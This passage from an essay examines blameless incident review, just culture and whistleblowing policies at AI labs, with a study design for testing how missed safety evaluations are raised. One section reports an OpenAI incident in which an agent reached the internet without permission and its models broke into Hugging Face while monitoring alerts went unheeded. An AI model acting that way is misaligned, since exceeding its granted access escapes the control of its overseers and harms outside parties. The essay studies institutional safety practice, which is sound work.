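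Hospitals took up the idea after *To Err Is Human* (1999), a US Institute of Medicine report, attributed most medical errors to faulty systems rather than reckless individuals. John Allspaw helped popularise it in software in 2012 by describing how engineers at Etsy, an online marketplace, could explain their mistakes in detail without fear of punishment.

Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes the software version step by step. A postmortem is a written record of an incident, and a team produces one like this:

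1. Decide in advance which incidents need a review. Google's triggers include lost data, a long outage, and a failure of monitoring that leaves a person to discover the problem. Anyone with a stake in an incident can also ask for one.
2. Write down what happened, what it affected and what people did about it. Colleagues edit and comment on the same document.
3. Look for the causes, on the assumption that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had.
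4. List the changes that would prevent a repeat, and give each a priority.
5. Have senior engineers check the draft. They ask whether it goes deep enough into the causes and whether the fixes are urgent enough.
6. Share the result widely and keep it where others can find it.

Google's example of finger-pointing is an engineer who complains about a system that keeps breaking and threatens to rewrite it alone, even though the engineer blames nobody. In the blameless version, the engineer proposes the same rewrite and explains how it would help future colleagues. So Google wants people to leave out their exasperation as well as blame, which may be hard for someone who has been up since three in the morning.

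Google says the practice has led to fewer outages but gives no figures, and its engineers were presumably improving the software in other ways too. In a later chapter, Google advises teams to start with a very basic procedure, again based on experience.

### Do people report more?

Air traffic controllers in Denmark used to risk punishment for what they reported, and they filed about 15 reports a year. A law passed in 2001 made the reports confidential and protected the people who filed them. Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, according to Peter Majgård Nørbjerg (2003), who worked for the country's air traffic control service. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50.

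After a Danish law protected air traffic controllers who reported incidents and made it an offence not to report them, reports rose 65-fold in a year. Danish airspace can't have become that much more dangerous, so controllers must have been leaving many incidents unreported. Because the law combined protection with obligation, a lab that only promised not to blame anyone might see a much smaller rise.

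Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, found the same pattern in hospitals by accident. For *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she compared eight nursing units and expected the better-led ones to make fewer medication errors, but their recorded error rates were higher. She suspected that nurses in those units were more willing to talk about errors. A researcher who didn't know the error rates then visited the units and ranked them by openness, and the ranking closely matched the rates. Eight units is a small sample, but the finding is a reason to be careful about judging a team by its incident count.

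Edmondson defined psychological safety as a shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks in a team, such as admitting a mistake or asking a basic question. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a furniture manufacturer, people in teams with more psychological safety were more likely to seek feedback and discuss errors. Doing well may also make teams feel safe, so the study doesn't show which comes first. Psychological safety also doesn't set a standard for safety practices, so a team could be comfortable discussing its failure to run evaluations and still never run them.

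The measurement problem would be just as bad in an AI lab. Suppose one team makes 10 mistakes and reports 8, and another makes 20 and reports 4. A manager who sees only the reports will wrongly conclude that the second team made fewer mistakes. One remedy is to plant known faults in test results, tell every team that this will happen from time to time, and compare the share of these faults that each team reports.

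### Honest errors and reckless ones

One objection to blameless review is that people who face no blame have less reason to be careful. Google's assumption that everyone acted sensibly on the information they had is also false in some cases, such as when an engineer invents a test result.

"Just culture" is an attempt to deal with this. The psychologist James Reason set out the idea in the 1990s, and David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, turned it into a scheme for hospitals in 2001. Marx separated human error from at-risk behaviour, in which people drift into a shortcut because they no longer see the danger or think it is justified. He reserved punishment mainly for recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious and unjustifiable risk. The same empty results page could be any of these:

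| What the engineer did | Category | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Thought a colleague had started the evaluation | Honest error | Make the release software show whether it is running |
| Skipped it because the team always does when it is late | At-risk behaviour | Coach the engineer, and change whatever made skipping normal |
| Knew the last version had failed, skipped the test and marked it complete | Recklessness | Discipline |

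James Reason suggested asking whether a colleague with the same training would probably have done what the engineer did in the same position. If so, punishing the engineer achieves little, because the next person will do it too. At a lab where everybody cuts corners, everybody would be excused under this test, and reviewers should look instead at the managers who let cutting corners become normal.

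People are therefore still held accountable. Someone who made an honest error still has to explain it and help fix it, and someone who was reckless still faces a penalty. The American and Danish systems show that people will file many reports even when deliberate violations remain punishable, but not that the penalty makes anyone more careful.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argues that people draw the line between error and recklessness more than they discover it, so it matters who draws it. An executive who set an impossible deadline has an interest in finding that the engineer was reckless. Hindsight makes this worse, because a skipped test looks far more reckless once somebody has used the model to empty a pensioner's bank account. A lab could reduce both problems by having people with no stake in the launch decide whether the engineer was reckless before they learn what harm followed.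 This seems sensible but is untested.

### OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face incident

Frontier labs have begun to publish their own incident reviews, such as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), about its models' break-in in July. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

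The review is blameless in the sense that OpenAI names no employee, but it is less clear about what people should have done. OpenAI wrote in the technical report, as quoted by The Next Web, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its shorter summary it wrote that they "should have". "Should have" is more useful because it sets a standard that the next person on call can try to meet.

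OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Whoever wants to continue now needs a good reason, while in June that burden apparently fell on whoever wanted to stop the test. An engineer can therefore halt a run without accusing anyone. OpenAI hasn't reported whether staff follow the rule, or whether the June alert would have counted as severe.

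OpenAI also hasn't explained why the warning from May went no further. The team may have kept quiet, or they may have told someone who didn't understand the warning. Psychological safety would help in the first case but not much in the second. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its practices affected the response.

### Who should raise a missed evaluation

In research on criticism, people took a kinder view of critics from their own group, which suggests that a teammate is better placed to criticise an engineer. But the teammate may have skipped the same test or want the same launch. A lab can therefore have a safety reviewer from outside the team check the results page and decide whether the release may go ahead, while someone on the team talks to the engineer. If the reviewer has to talk to the engineer, explaining the reason for the criticism should help, because this made people less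 suspicious of outsiders in one small study.

The manager who set the deadline is a poor choice for this conversation, because an engineer who thinks the deadline was the problem will find it hard to say so to the person who decides their bonus.

The evidence for choosing insiders is only moderate, and nobody has tested whether having different people handle the decision and the conversation works better than leaving both to one person.

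### Credit for careful work

Google recommends rewarding good postmortems both with praise and in performance reviews. At a company-wide meeting in 2014, an engineer described a release that had taken down a critical service for four minutes. The engineer had tested the change thoroughly and reversed it at once. Colleagues awarded the engineer two small cash bonuses, and an audience of thousands, including Google's founders, applauded.

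A story like this probably makes it easier for the next person to admit a mistake. But if the engineer's tests had caught the fault beforehand, there would have been no outage and no applause. Promotion committees have the same difficulty rewarding prevention, because they can see a launch but not an accident that didn't happen.

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained that if people divide their effort between two tasks and their employer rewards only the one that is easy to measure, they will neglect the other. Counting completed safety evaluations would help somewhat, but engineers could respond by running many easy ones. A committee could instead read one of the candidate's evaluations closely and ask whether it could have found a serious problem. A careful test would earn full credit even if it found nothing or delayed the launch. The committee could also ask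 what the candidate did the last time a result was bad.

The theory is well established, but whether promotion credit gets engineers at a frontier lab to test more carefully is unknown.

### Routes for raising concerns

Some concerns can't wait for a review, and some involve the people who would run it. Under OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, revised in January (OpenAI, 2026), employees can use an anonymous line, and the company promises not to retaliate against anyone who raises a concern in good faith.

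The company treats reports of intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct reports. It aims to acknowledge them within two business days, investigates them, and normally gives an update within 30 days. Other worries, such as a gap in the launch process, count as AI safety concerns. The compliance team discusses these with experts and can pass them to senior leaders or a committee of the board. This process isn't a formal investigation, and the policy sets no deadline for it.

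The two routes are separate for a good reason, since many safety concerns are honest disagreements and nobody wants an inquiry into every one. But a colleague who finds an empty results page can't tell whether the engineer forgot the test or evaded it, and so doesn't know which route to use. Setting a deadline for both routes would easily solve this.

In the policy, OpenAI asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether it was "made with good intent", soundly reasoned and properly debated. If it was, OpenAI adds, disagreement alone doesn't mean that something has gone wrong. This is fair advice for ordinary disagreements. But people in the labs already tend to believe that their colleagues mean well, so they will judge almost any decision, including a bad one, to be well intended.

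The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports employees who report problems, judged OpenAI's policy on raising concerns the most comprehensive from any frontier lab. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), it found that OpenAI had at least partly met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But it found no way to appeal an outcome, no figures on how many people use the system, and no assurance that the promises go beyond what the law already requires. AIWI welcomed the new deadlines without mentioning that they apply only to misconduct. They are still an improvement, because OpenAI had answered in a late 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute that its policy had no specific timelines.

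Other labs have published less:

- Anthropic released a policy in December 2025 for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety commitments. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports went to Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, and reports about him went to its president. Anthropic also promised internal and external reviews of whether it follows the policy. Anthropic posted an update in March 2026. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes two further channels, one for emergencies and one for suggesting improvements.
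- Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that its policy was public and pointed to Google's code of conduct. AIWI doesn't count this as publishing the full policy.
- xAI said that it had a policy but kept it private. Of the concerns that the survey listed, its policy covered only violations of the law, so it wouldn't cover a skipped test that no law requires.

One company, which The Information doesn't name, answered AIWI's request for publication with a cease-and-desist letter.

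A published policy is little use to people who don't trust it. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* quotes one insider who thought official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". Another felt uncomfortable even asking how the procedure worked. These are individual remarks, but AIWI also cites figures that give some reason for caution, from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial wrongdoing. People who had first reported inside their company accounted for three-quarters of the successful cases in 2021 and 95% of the retaliation cases. If both figures described the same population, people who reported internally would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation (95/75 compared with 5/25). The populations differ somewhat, however, and a company is unlikely to retaliate against someone it doesn't know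 has reported.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Her former colleagues can't tell who is right, but they still have to decide whether to object to the next launch.

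### The October dismissals

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers feared that the way OpenAI talked about their dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

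Korbak said he had lost his job over how he communicated with METR, the non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Wang's account is more relevant to blameless review. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) writes that Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. Koch leads AIWI and isn't neutral, and OpenAI hasn't given its side in any detail. But if Wang's colleagues believe her, they will conclude that reporting a mistake quickly is dangerous, and a written policy is unlikely to persuade them otherwise.

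The dispute also exposes a gap in the Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI protects reports to outside authorities, meaning government bodies. An evaluator such as METR isn't one, so employees need permission to talk to it. OpenAI (2026) repeated in January that employees may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects. A lab that invites evaluators in could give the staff who work with them a written list of what they may share, and name someone who can answer questions the same day.

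Employees at Google DeepMind in London are also frustrated by legally binding limits on what they can tell the public, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026).

Open dissent sometimes succeeds. According to Curi, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had publicly criticised. But Curi is describing some of the world's most sought-after scientists. A junior engineer with an unfinished evaluation has much less bargaining power and needs a procedure that works for people the lab could easily replace.

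### The empty results page, reviewed

Under these arrangements, the engineer who released a model on Friday without its misuse evaluation would run the evaluation on Monday, when a teammate asked. The review would meet on Wednesday, and its written record would begin, "For three days, people could use a model that nobody had tested to see whether it would help with fraud or violence." This sentence gives a moral reason to care without naming a culprit.

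The engineer writes the first draft, which gives them a chance to put things right. It turns out that another team had the computing time until Saturday, and that the release form accepted an empty results field. The team agrees that the lab will reserve computing time for evaluations, and that the release software will block a release unless it has either a results file or an exception that a named manager has signed, with a reason.

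In a review like this, people can easily take comfort in blaming everything on the system. So the chair also asks what the engineer could have done with the authority they had. The engineer could have called the safety team, or at least mentioned the gap in the release notes. The chair asks the manager the same question about the deadline.

Under a rule that everyone has read beforehand, anyone who invents a result, marks an unfinished test as complete or hides a known failure faces discipline, whether or not the model hurts anyone. If the records suggest such misconduct, the chair stops the review and hands the case to separate investigators. If the review handled these cases itself, engineers would soon treat every review as a disciplinary hearing and say as little as possible. An engineer who keeps skipping tests after coaching, despite having the time and computing power to run them,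 should also expect the lab to reclassify the behaviour from at-risk to reckless.

The software change has the best support, because better tools made a large difference in the password experiments. The opening sentence of the record is based on the hospital hand-washing experiment, and the penalty is based on aviation practice rather than any experiment. Someone should also count the exceptions, because if a manager signs one for every release, the signature is no more useful than the empty box it replaced.

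### An experiment with the three messages

None of this shows which of the reviewer's three messages works best. To find out, a lab could randomly assign teams to receive the accusation, the craft message or the moral appeal whenever someone misses an evaluation. Teammates show one another their messages, so the lab would assign whole teams, even though assigning individuals would be simpler. Researchers would then use the computer logs to count how many engineers completed the evaluation within, say, five working days. Someone who doesn't know which message each engineer received would check the quality of the tests.

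Suppose 40% complete it after one message and 50% after another. The number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385.

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The middle part measures how much results vary by chance.

Eight engineers on the same team, with the same manager and deadline, tend to behave alike, so they provide less information than eight strangers. If the correlation within teams is 0.1, researchers have to multiply the sample by 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.7, which brings it to about 655 people, or 82 teams, for each message. Testing three messages would require 246 teams and almost 2,000 engineers.

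Even this may be optimistic. The studies of workplace criticism suggested a gap closer to 44% versus 50% in one case. Detecting that gap would take about 1,840 people per message. Adding the plain request as a fourth message would enlarge the study by a third.

A single lab would struggle to collect enough cases. A frontier lab may employ thousands of people, but many of them never run an evaluation. The accusation also has to be true, so only engineers who have just missed an evaluation can take part. If 1,000 engineers each had one evaluation due every month and missed 5% of them, the lab would collect 50 cases a month and need more than three years to reach 2,000. If each team supplied only one or two cases, the correction for teams would almost disappear, but the lab would still need 1,155 cases, which would take nearly two years to collect. By then the lab would have reorganised its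 teams and replaced its models several times.

There are also practical objections. A lab can't leave half its missed evaluations undone for an experiment, so someone else would have to run them after the five days. Lawyers may not welcome a precise record of every test the company missed. Some engineers will resent learning that their employer randomly selected them to receive an insult, and a screenshot of the accusation could reach every other team within hours.

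Several labs could pool their cases under one plan, though they would have to trust one another with embarrassing data. It would be easier to start with a lower-stakes practice that people miss more often, such as documenting a model's limits. Researchers could also hire freelancers, as in the password experiment, and send each of them one of the messages after an incomplete first submission. Freelancers don't share a team or a mission, so their results might not apply to a lab, but a few hundred of them would be enough to show whether the accusation does serious damage. Researchers could also ask some of them the Moral Self-Image Scale's questions right afterwards to see whether the accusation had changed how moral they felt.
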